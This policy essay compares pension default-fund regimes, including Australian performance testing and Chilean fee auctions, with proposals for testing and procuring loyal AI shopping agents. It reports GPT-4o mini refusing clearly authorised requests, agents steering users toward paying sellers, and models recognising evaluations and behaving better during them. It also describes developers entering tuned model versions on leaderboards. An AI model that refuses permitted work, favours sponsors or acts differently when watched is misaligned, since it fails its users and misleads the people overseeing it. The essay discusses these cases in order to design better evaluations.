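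All of this evidence comes from funds and from firms that work with them, and many of them would like an easier test. Treasury described the evidence as "anecdotal" in 2024. A proper study would compare funds' holdings before and after 2021, and check whether funds that nearly failed moved closer to the benchmark than funds with a comfortable lead. It seems safe to say that hugging happens, but without such a study we can't safely say how much it costs. Hugging isn't always bad for savers, since it is cheap and many of the strategies it replaces would have lost money.

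APRA says a small number of products outside MySuper passed the performance test partly because their trustees paid rebates to members. Members gain only as long as the trustee keeps paying, and APRA says it expects such rebates to last.

### Changing the test without spoiling it

The government has reviewed the test three times. After the first review, in 2022, it added asset classes, replaced some indices and lengthened the testing period, which reached ten years in 2024. In the second review, also in 2024, it considered replacing the formula. In the third, from May to June 2026, it considered a separate category for "emerging assets", a test based on risk, regular reviews of the benchmarks and wider coverage.

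Emerging assets, such as renewable energy projects and young companies, would have to beat inflation by a fixed margin instead of matching an index. ASFA supports this but warns that funds could exploit it. A fund might have 5% of its money in an infrastructure project that earns 6% a year while the infrastructure index earns 9%. The project lowers the fund's score by 0.15 points. If the fund could reclassify it as an emerging asset with a target of 5.5%, the project would raise the score by 0.025 points. The fund would gain 0.175 points, about a third of the shortfall at which a fund fails the test, without buying or selling anything. ASFA would therefore limit the category to new purchases and to 5% of a fund's planned asset mix. ASFA also says the change would not reduce index hugging in large asset classes such as listed shares.

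The proposed risk test would compare each fund with a simple portfolio that is equally volatile. This would finally expose a poor mix of assets. But ASFA expects funds would then stay close to the simple portfolio and end up less diversified than they are now. Funds could also make themselves look safer by buying more assets that rarely have a market price.

Hannam (2026) reports in *Renewables in line for a super boost* that in November 2026 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, moved to open up A$90 billion for emerging assets. The products that APRA tests hold about A$1.8 trillion, and 5% of that is A$90 billion, so the figure looks like the most that funds could invest under a 5% cap, not a forecast of what they will invest. Moloney had argued for leaving the formula alone unless there was compelling evidence that another one would serve members at least as well. Every exception makes it a little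 easier for a bad fund to pass the test, and that fund's members are unlikely to notice.

### Britain's value-for-money framework

Britain's value-for-money framework will instead compare workplace default funds on investment performance, costs and quality of service. Professional Pensions' *DWP publishes consultation on VfM framework* (2026) describes the 13 July consultation as a shift from cost to overall value.

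Each default would get a coloured rating instead of a pass or a fail. In January 2026 the regulators proposed four ratings: red, amber, light green and dark green. A plan with a poor rating would have to improve, and one that couldn't might have to move its savers elsewhere. The first ratings are due in 2028.

Under these proposals, trustees and governance committees would rate their own plans, using figures that everyone publishes in the same format. Professional Pensions' *DWP urged to use 2028 as a 'true test' phase* (2026) reports industry complaints that this would let plans "mark their own homework". Aegon, a large provider, wants the authorities to treat 2028 as a trial.

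The complaint is fair. A plan with mediocre returns, average costs and a very good phone line could be rated amber or green depending on how much weight the phone line gets, and the people setting that weight would be judging their own work. Australian trustees don't have this discretion, because APRA calculates the score.

But the British design also has an advantage, because it is harder for a plan to score well just by staying close to a benchmark when several measures count and someone has to weigh them. The regulator could improve the design by calculating a provisional rating from the published figures and requiring any plan that wants a better one to explain why. That would leave some room for judgement while making generous self-assessments easy to spot.

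### A loyalty test for AI agents

People could test an AI agent before relying on it. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents a test built for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, with 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses.

The agent receives a contract listing its duties and a file with the user's instructions, such as spending limits, approved sellers and things never to buy. It then handles a request. Seven simple programs check particular points, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm or let a seller's payment influence its choice. Finally, another language model reads the whole response and judges whether the agent served the user as the contract required.

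Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model gave users a proper chance to catch mistakes in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed it in all 7 business scenarios and in 33 of the 40 consumer ones. It failed some scenarios because it was too cautious and refused requests that the user had clearly authorised. An agent that is too cautious about exceeding its authority can fail its user by doing nothing, much as employers once failed workers by putting their savings in cash to avoid lawsuits.

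Only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest. The model passed all three, but this is weak evidence, because an agent that favoured the paying seller half the time would pass three independent tests one time in eight. To be 95% sure that an agent favours the seller less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure.

Greenwood acknowledges that the scenarios were hand-picked rather than sampled from real requests, that nobody has measured how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, and that the model was a stand-in for a finished product. The model also worked under a contract that none of the big companies offers. Greenwood checked the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none committed the company to a duty of loyalty.

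The sponsored-flight experiment by Wu and colleagues is a much tougher loyalty test, although they didn't call it one, and most models did badly in it. Wu and colleagues used instructions that favoured the company, while Greenwood's favoured the user. The two results are compatible, but a deployer that wants to steer its users won't write a contract like Greenwood's. A useful test therefore has to run the agent with the deployer's real instructions.

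### What is easier to test than a fund

The biggest advantage is speed. If a fund has a tracking error of 2 percentage points and its manager's choices cost savers half a point a year, it takes about 61 years of returns to distinguish the loss from luck at the usual 5% significance level, by which time the first savers have retired and most have died.

Suppose a shopping agent overpays by 3% on average, and single purchases vary by about 10% either way. By the same calculation, detecting the overpayment takes 43 purchases, which a tester could finish in an afternoon.

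Testers can also repeat a request with only the user's wealth changed, as Priyanshu and colleagues did.

Testing an agent with invented customers works when a good answer is easy to recognise. A tester who sends an agent to buy a particular kettle knows within seconds whether it overpaid. If the agent chooses a pension or an insurance policy, the tester can check the fees and exclusions straight away, but not whether the choice will turn out well. Experts would have to agree in advance which options suit each invented customer, and any mistakes they made would carry over into the test.

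An agent test could also repeat the main flaw of the Australian test, which compares each fund with a benchmark built from the fund's own asset mix. If the tester checks only whether the agent chose the best offer it found, an agent limited to shops that pay the deployer can get a perfect score while its users overpay. The tester has to compare each purchase with the whole market, including shops the deployer left out.

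### When the model knows it is a test

A fund manager knows about the Australian test and plans for it. An AI model may be able to tell that a particular request is a test, and then behave better than usual.

Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time. The figure for people was 92%. Both found tests easier to recognize when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat, which is a problem for tests of shopping agents. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

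A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual, so recognition alone isn't a reason to discard the result. The tester needs to know whether the model behaves differently outside the test. If an agent picks the sponsor's product in 5% of test purchases and 20% of comparable real ones, the test doesn't reliably show how the agent makes real purchases, whatever caused the difference.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had found the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Testers can check an AI agent in a similar way by opening a normal account, behaving like a customer and buying real things. They can also replay requests from real users who have agreed to it, which look less artificial than requests written for a test.

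Developers can also cause this problem themselves. Greenwood's scenarios are public, so anyone can check them, but developers can also train on them. Developers can also submit a special version of a model for testing. In April 2025, Meta entered a customised version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular ranking based on users' votes, where it came second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked far lower.

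Training an agent to pass a test makes it better if the test covers what users care about. Australian funds that cut their fees to pass a performance test helped their members in the same way. The harm comes from what the test leaves out. An agent trained to get the lowest price could learn to buy insurance that covers very little.

### Who should run the tests, and on what

Deployers should test their own agents before release, because only they can fix the problems they find. But an outsider should run any test that decides whether a company may take on new users, for the same reason that British pension plans shouldn't rate themselves.

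The tester needs access to the agent exactly as customers get it, with the deployer's standing instructions, its list of shops and its deals with sellers. Some companies won't give this access voluntarily. In Britain, the FCA could require firms it authorises to provide it, and the CMA has powers over shopping agents under consumer law. Consumer groups can't demand the standing instructions, but they can make test purchases through ordinary accounts, and the company wouldn't know which customers were testers.

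The cases should concentrate on situations in which the company's interest or the model's habits pull away from the user's.

| Case | What the tester changes | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical products, one of which pays commission | Which seller pays, and the price difference | The agent's choice follows the payment |
| A request for the cheapest option | The user's apparent wealth | Richer users pay more |
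| A broken appliance that is worth repairing | Whether the deployer earns anything from a repair | The agent recommends a new one |
| Cheap insurance with a serious exclusion | How clearly the policy states it | The agent buys it without a warning |
| A routine purchase well within the user's limits | How close the price is to the limit | The agent refuses, or keeps asking permission |

The first row should include very small price differences, because deployers are most tempted to steer users when each user loses little. The last row is there because a test that penalized only disloyalty would reward agents for doing as little as possible.

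The tester should keep the exact test cases secret and write new ones each time. It would also have to work much faster than APRA. The Australian rule closes a product after two failures a year apart, and by then a deployer may have replaced the model several times. The tester would need to repeat the main cases whenever the model or the deployer's instructions changed, and make test purchases from the live service in between.

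Telling users about a failure won't be enough. Ten weeks after APRA published its first test results, only about 7% of the accounts in the funds that failed had closed, even though the trustees had written to their members.

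## Public providers and auctions for default customers

Warning savers about a bad fund does little if they stay in it. A government can instead choose the default provider. Sweden, Britain and the United States each have a public pension provider, while Chile makes private companies compete for new workers by offering lower fees.

### Three public providers

Since 2000, a state agency called AP7 has invested for Swedes who don't choose a fund for the individual part of their public pension. AP7's annual report, *Års- och hållbarhetsredovisning 2025* (2026), reports about six million savers and 1,500 billion kronor in assets. The law requires AP7 to invest solely in the interest of savers. The government appoints AP7's nine board members for their expertise and has the agency's work evaluated every year, but doesn't give it the kind of directives that other Swedish agencies receive. AP7 charges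 less than 0.1% a year.

AP7 aims to beat Sweden's main, wage-linked state pension by at least 2 percentage points a year. From 2000 to 2025 it earned an average of 11.0% a year, weighted by how much money it held at the time, while the state pension grew by 3.4%. But AP7 holds mostly shares and uses borrowing to add risk, which made the target easy to meet in a period when shares did well. It lost 10.5% in 2011 and 9.5% in 2022.

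A fairer comparison is with people in the same scheme who picked their own funds. Only 13% of them have beaten the default over the long term, although about half did in 2025, according to European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden’s premium pension system outperform AP7*. Those who switched funds more often tended to earn less. Some of AP7's lead comes from taking risk, so a long fall in share prices would shrink it.

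Britain set up NEST, the National Employment Savings Trust, because private providers had little interest in small firms with low-paid staff. NEST must accept any employer that wants to use it for automatic enrolment. It is a public corporation that answers to Parliament through the Department for Work and Pensions, and it owes its members the same duties as any other trustee. It has more than 13 million members, many of whom other providers might have turned away.

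NEST started with a government loan. It has charged 0.3% of savings a year, plus 1.8% of each new contribution to help repay the loan. This combination favours people who stay longer. Suppose someone pays in £2,000 at the end of each year and earns 5% a year before charges. After five years they have about £150 less than they would with a single yearly charge of 0.5%, but after 40 years they have about £6,500 more.

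A public provider can still misjudge what its savers need. NEST at first put its youngest members in cautious investments for several years, because it feared that an early loss would make them stop saving. According to the life-cycle argument, these members should have held the most shares.

The Thrift Savings Plan serves American federal employees and members of the armed forces. The president appoints the five members of its board, with the Senate's approval. A 1986 law makes most of its core funds track market indices, and private companies bid for the contracts to manage them. The funds cost roughly 0.05% a year, or $25 on savings of $50,000, and anyone can compare an index fund's returns with its index. The plan's default was less impressive until 2015, because new employees who made no choice went into a fund of government securities that never falls in value but grows slowly. New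 employees who make no choice now go into a target-date fund.

### Political claims on the money

A government that controls a default fund may want to use the money for purposes other than pensions. Sweden and the United States both limit this by law. AP7 can't vote at the shareholder meetings of Swedish companies, so ministers can't use people's pensions to influence those companies. The Thrift Savings Plan's board can't vote its shares either, and it can't favour particular companies because it has to follow an index.

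Political pressure can still influence the choice of index. In 2020 the board planned to move its international fund to an index that included Chinese companies, but postponed the change after the White House objected. In 2023 it chose an index without China or Hong Kong. The pressure to exclude China came from foreign policy, and savers may have gained or lost from the exclusion.

The American government also uses the plan's fund of government securities to free up room to borrow when it nears its legal debt limit. The Treasury can temporarily stop investing the fund's money but must later restore it with interest, so savers lose nothing as long as the government pays.

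NEST has fewer such protections. It joined private providers in promising to invest more in private assets, including British ones. As a public corporation, it may find it harder than a private company to refuse a request from ministers.

### Chile's auctions for new workers

Chilean workers pay 10% of their wages into an account with a private manager, known as an AFP. They pay the manager's fee on top, also as a percentage of wages. Since 2010 the regulator has held an auction roughly every two years for everyone who is about to join the system.

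In Chile's auction, the bidder with the lowest fee wins, as the award notice in the country's official gazette, Diario Oficial (2025), confirms. Bids must also be below the lowest fee already on the market. The winner must charge the fee it bid to all its members, old and new, for two years, and new workers generally have to stay with the winner for that time.

*Rentabilidad y Comisiones AFP* (Lorca, 2024) lists the winning fees up to 2023, and *AFP Uno se consagra como la más barata* (Ruiz, 2025) reports the latest.

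| Period for new workers | Winner | Fee (% of wages) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Modelo | 1.14 |
| 2012–2014 | Modelo | 0.77 |
| 2014–2016 | PlanVital | 0.47 |
| 2016–2018 | PlanVital | 0.41 |
| 2018 auction | Nobody | None |
| 2019–2021 | Uno | 0.69 |
| 2021–2023 | Modelo | 0.58 |
| 2023–2025 | Uno | 0.49 |
| 2025–2027 | Uno | 0.46 |

Modelo and Uno were new companies that used the auctions to enter the market. Uno, founded in 2019, now has over 1.5 million members, or 12.5% of the total (Mardones, *AFP Uno superó los 1,5 millones de afiliados*). Lorca finds that the average fee across all managers fell from 1.5% of wages in 2010 to 1.11% in July 2024. Managers' return on equity also fell, from an average of 25.9% in 2010–2015 to 13.4% after that, which suggests that part of the fee reduction came out of their profits.

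But 55% of members gained nothing, because their managers stayed out of the auctions and kept their fees high. Three of the largest, Provida, Cuprum and Capital, still charged about 1.45% of a worker's pay in 2024, three times what Uno charged. Lorca estimates that each of these managers loses only about half a percentage point of market share a year by charging so much.

The rule that a winner must charge everyone the same fee keeps big managers from bidding. Suppose a manager has a million members who each earn $10,000 a year and pay 1.45% of their salary in fees, for a total of $145 million. If it wins 400,000 new workers with a bid of 0.45%, it has 1.4 million members, but its fee revenue falls to $63 million. A newcomer with no members would gain $18 million from the same bid.

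Harrison, Parada and Villena reach the same conclusion from a formal model in *Sobre el diseño y desempeño de la licitación de nuevos afiliados*. They note that the number of bidders fell from four in the first auction to one in the fourth. Two managers bid for the 2023 contract, with Modelo offering 0.57%, as Mediabanco reported at the time, but the official notice for 2025 records an offer only from Uno. A lone bidder has to offer only slightly less than the current lowest fee.

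PlanVital nearly tripled its fee to 1.16% after its last contract ran out in 2018. Almost six years later, it had lost just 3.2% of its market share. The auction had given it a large group of passive customers, whom it could charge much more once the price guarantee expired.

### What a low fee leaves out

Harrison and colleagues criticise the auctions for ignoring investment returns and service. In their data, which end in 2016, PlanVital earned lower returns than other managers while it held the contract. Lorca also covers later years and finds that PlanVital and Modelo combined low fees with above-average returns. So a low bid doesn't reliably mean poor returns, but the auction does nothing to prevent them.

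A poor manager does more damage to a worker who has already saved more. A worker who earns $10,000 a year might pay about $100 a year less in fees by moving to the cheapest manager. If that manager's returns are one percentage point lower, the worker loses $10 a year in returns on savings of $1,000, but $400 on savings of $40,000. At savings of $10,000, the lost returns equal the reduction in fees. New workers have small balances, so an auction based on fees suits them better than it suits people halfway through their careers.

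Chileans pay the fee on top of their contributions, so a lower fee raises their take-home pay but not their pension, whereas lower returns reduce their pension.

Chile has a partial safeguard. Each manager must keep a reserve of its own money, equal to 1% of the funds it manages, and use it to compensate members if returns fall too far below the average. This gives the manager a stake in members' returns, but also a reason to hold much the same investments as other managers.

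### Auctions for existing members

A 2025 reform will extend the auctions to people who already have a manager. Every 24 months, a random 10% of members who haven't retired will move to the manager that offers the lowest fee, according to the Subsecretaría de Previsión Social's *Minuta Reforma Previsional*, a government summary. If Uno's 1.5 million members are 12.5% of the total, the system has about 12 million members, so each auction could move around a million people.

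The new rules deal with several weaknesses of the old ones. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Conoce cuales son los principales contenidos de la aprobada reforma previsional* (2025), the winner must hold its fee for five years. If it raises the fee in the five years after that, the regulator can put a larger share of its members up for auction. Managers with over 25% of all members can't win. Members who are selected can refuse to move, or switch managers later.

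The auctions will still take a long time to reach everyone. If each draw is independent, a member has a 59% chance of not being picked in any of the first five auctions, which would take about a decade. The threat of losing customers may change managers' behavior sooner. Vizcarra (2026), in *Cambios en gerencias, más contacto con afiliados y encuestas*, reports that managers are already contacting members more often, ahead of a first auction due by August 2027 and an award that December. More contact could mean better service, but managers could also use it to talk members out of moving to a cheaper rival.

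The companies Fintual and Multiplica want to enter the market, and *Las definiciones de Fintual y Multiplica* (Marusic, 2026) reports that the auction is part of the attraction. The timetable is uncertain. In July the government was considering delaying or redesigning the auction, and either change would need Congress's approval (Marusic, 2026, *El dilema del gobierno en la reforma de pensiones*). The head of the pension advisory council has also warned in an interview that markets could suffer if Chile holds the auction in the same year as it introduces new funds for each generation (Pelfort, 2026, *Presidente del Consejo Consultivo Previsional*).

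Recent losses have made investment quality harder to ignore. In October 2026, *Tras pérdidas de las AFP, Gobierno pide a afiliados postergar su jubilación* (El Mostrador, 2026) reported a 10.39% fall in Fund E, the most cautious of Chile's pension funds. The labour minister advised people to put off retiring. *Superintendente de Pensiones por exclusión de las AFP en el ahorro* (Pelfort, 2026) reports that the regulator has begun proceedings against all seven managers over losses in their two most cautious funds. These include managers that charge high fees, so paying more evidently didn't protect members from losses.

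Peru holds similar auctions. Gestión's *Octava licitación de afiliados al sistema de pensiones* (2026) says the next one, in January 2027, will decide which provider gets the workers who join the pension system between June 2027 and May 2029.

### New Zealand's reselection

New Zealand judges providers on more than price. Workers who join KiwiSaver, its national savings scheme, without choosing a fund go to one of the government-appointed default providers. In 2021 the government reviewed all nine, dropped five (AMP, ANZ, ASB, Fisher Funds and Mercer) and added Simplicity and Smartshares, which made six from December 2021.

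Members who had never made a choice moved from the dropped providers' default funds to one of the six. ANZ and ASB were dropped despite being well known and among the country's biggest banks. A provider that wants to keep its passive customers therefore has to worry about the next review, even if none of them would leave by themselves.

The government also required the new default funds to hold a balanced mix of investments, with more shares than the old conservative funds. Because it set the mix before choosing providers, it could compare their fees for roughly the same product and judge their service to members separately. It also used the contracts to bar default funds from investing in fossil fuel production.

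### Sweden's open marketplace

In 2000 Sweden let almost any licensed fund company sell to savers who wanted to choose their own funds. The government expected competition to keep quality high, but companies could also win customers with persuasive salespeople.

Falcon Funds, a group of funds registered in Malta, attracted about 22,000 savers and 2.4 billion kronor. The Swedish Pensions Agency removed the funds from its marketplace in 2016, and much of the money turned out to be missing. The fraud harmed some of the savers who had followed official encouragement to choose a fund, but not those who had stayed in the default.

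Sweden first tightened the entry rules. In 2019, a government inquiry proposed that the state select the funds itself, and in 2022 a new agency took over the job. The agency invites companies to compete for places in each category of fund.

Barr and Diamond (2020), in *Refining the choice architecture in the Swedish Premium Pension*, supported the change. They doubted that even a very good agency could reliably pick the best funds, but thought it could at least exclude some bad ones. They cited a study of American employers that found no significant difference in later performance between the funds employers added to their plans and those they dropped. The employers' choices did better than funds picked at random but worse than index funds.

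Past results are a poor guide to future ones, and a good fund can get worse when its manager or strategy changes. If a rejected company can demand proof in court that its fund is worse than one the agency accepted, the agency may have to accept nearly everything. Barr and Diamond also expect savers to ask for compensation when a state-selected fund does badly. They would have the government cover losses from fraud but not from poor investment.

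They therefore suggest steering most people towards AP7 or a few index funds. An index fund is much easier to buy by auction, because the buyer can specify the index and check whether the manager has tracked it.

### A public AI service

Mills recommends that Britain explore something like a public provider for AI. The service would be free and give people reliable information and guidance on matters such as debt, pensions, savings and fraud. Mills warns that otherwise the best help may go to people who can pay for it, while others rely on tools with commercial interests built in.

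The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that already offers free guidance, could run it, and the FCA could bring the partners together. The partners might combine existing services behind one interface, commission a company to build a new one, or let the industry run it under public-interest rules. Mills leaves the funding open, and the FCA's leadership must decide whether to pursue the idea.

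This would give people guidance, not move their money as an agent would. It would also lack NEST's main advantage, which is that NEST gets customers who never chose it because British employers must put their workers in some pension. Nobody has to use an AI service, so a public one would have to win people over from general-purpose tools like ChatGPT. About 26% of British adults already trust such tools for financial advice.

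If the service became popular, ministers might be tempted to have it promote British investments or discourage benefit claims. A legal duty to act solely in users' interest, like AP7's, would help prevent this. Publishing the service's instructions would also help, since a small change in wording could affect millions of answers.

### Buying agents for many people

Governments and employers already buy AI assistants in bulk, mostly for work and study. In 2025 California State University arranged access to ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and staff. That August, the American government's purchasing agency announced deals that let federal agencies use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents.

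At these prices, an auction on cost is useless because the bids are nearly identical and don't reflect what the service costs to run. The companies presumably hope agencies will stay when the price goes up, as PlanVital's members did. A buyer could protect itself by fixing the price for several years and paying in advance for the cost of leaving.

Personal agents that shop or manage money would be harder to buy by auction. Chile's pension managers earn most of their income from the fee they bid, but a company that runs an agent can also earn money from sellers. Suppose two agents each cost $20 a year per user to run. One earns only its subscription fee, so it has to bid at least $20. The other earns $150 by steering users' purchases, so it can bid zero and still make $130. The second agent would win the auction even though it costs users more overall.

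The buyer could ban payments from sellers, and then both agents would need at least $20. Choosing on price would then favor the agent that is cheapest to run, which might use a weaker model and compare fewer offers. So the buyer would also have to set a minimum quality and retest whenever the model changed. This seems feasible for routine purchases, which are about as easy to specify as an index fund, but not for insurance.

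A reserve like Chile's could also protect users. The winning company would deposit money in advance, and this money would compensate users if test purchases showed that the agent regularly overpaid.

An employer choosing an AI agent for its staff would face the same temptation as one choosing a pension, because a company could offer the agent for free and recover the cost from what workers buy.

### The assistant that comes with the phone

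Most people's first AI agent will probably be an assistant already installed on their phone or computer. Mills points out that whoever controls that assistant may influence which products it shows people and how it ranks them.

Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the preset search engine in Apple's browser. When companies compete for a default position this way, the money goes to the device maker and the highest payment wins, the opposite of Chile's auction. In the example of the two agents, a loyal company that charged users $30 could pay the phone maker up to $10 per user, while the company that steers purchases could pay up to $130.

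Europe has tried something similar with search engines. After an EU antitrust decision, Google began showing new Android users a list of search engines to choose from, and from 2020 it auctioned places on the list. Companies bid the amount they would pay each time a user picked them. DuckDuckGo, which collects little data about its users, complained that this favoured companies that made the most money per user. Google dropped the auction in 2021 and made places on the list free.

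In 2025 a US federal judge barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, but let it keep paying for placement. Rivals can now compete for that placement more often, though a phone maker still gains most by choosing the company that pays most.

A regulator could instead require a free list, in random order, of assistants that had passed a loyalty test. This would be closer to New Zealand's approach, and no one would have to identify the best assistant.

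### Taking an agent's memory to a rival

All these contests work better if people can switch providers. A pension is easy to move because the new provider needs only the money and a few personal details. Switching AI agents is harder if the old one holds years of preferences, a list of trusted sellers, spending limits, and access to email and bank accounts.

European and British data protection law lets people get a machine-readable copy of much of the data they have given a company. It doesn't clearly cover what the company has inferred about them, which may be the most useful part of an agent's memory. Some companies have voluntarily made switching easier. When Anthropic extended Claude's memory feature to more users in October 2025, it let them import memories from other assistants and export their own.

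A new agent may not behave the same way with a copied memory, though. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, models given the same profile and the same request for the cheapest flight recommended very different fares. Any payment system will apply a £200 spending limit in the same way, but the effect of a note that the user "prefers good value" depends on how the model interprets it. People would do best to keep their firm rules with their bank or in a separate file, where a new agent can use them without interpreting them.

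Access to accounts shouldn't move automatically. The user needs to cancel the old agent's permissions and grant new ones, or two companies end up with access to the same bank account. This also limits how far a government could copy Chile's new auctions, which move a random tenth of savers to a cheaper manager. Those savers still own the money that is transferred, but doing the same with AI agents would hand users' emails, purchases and perhaps medical records to a company they had never heard of. Few people would regard a user's failure to object as consent to that.
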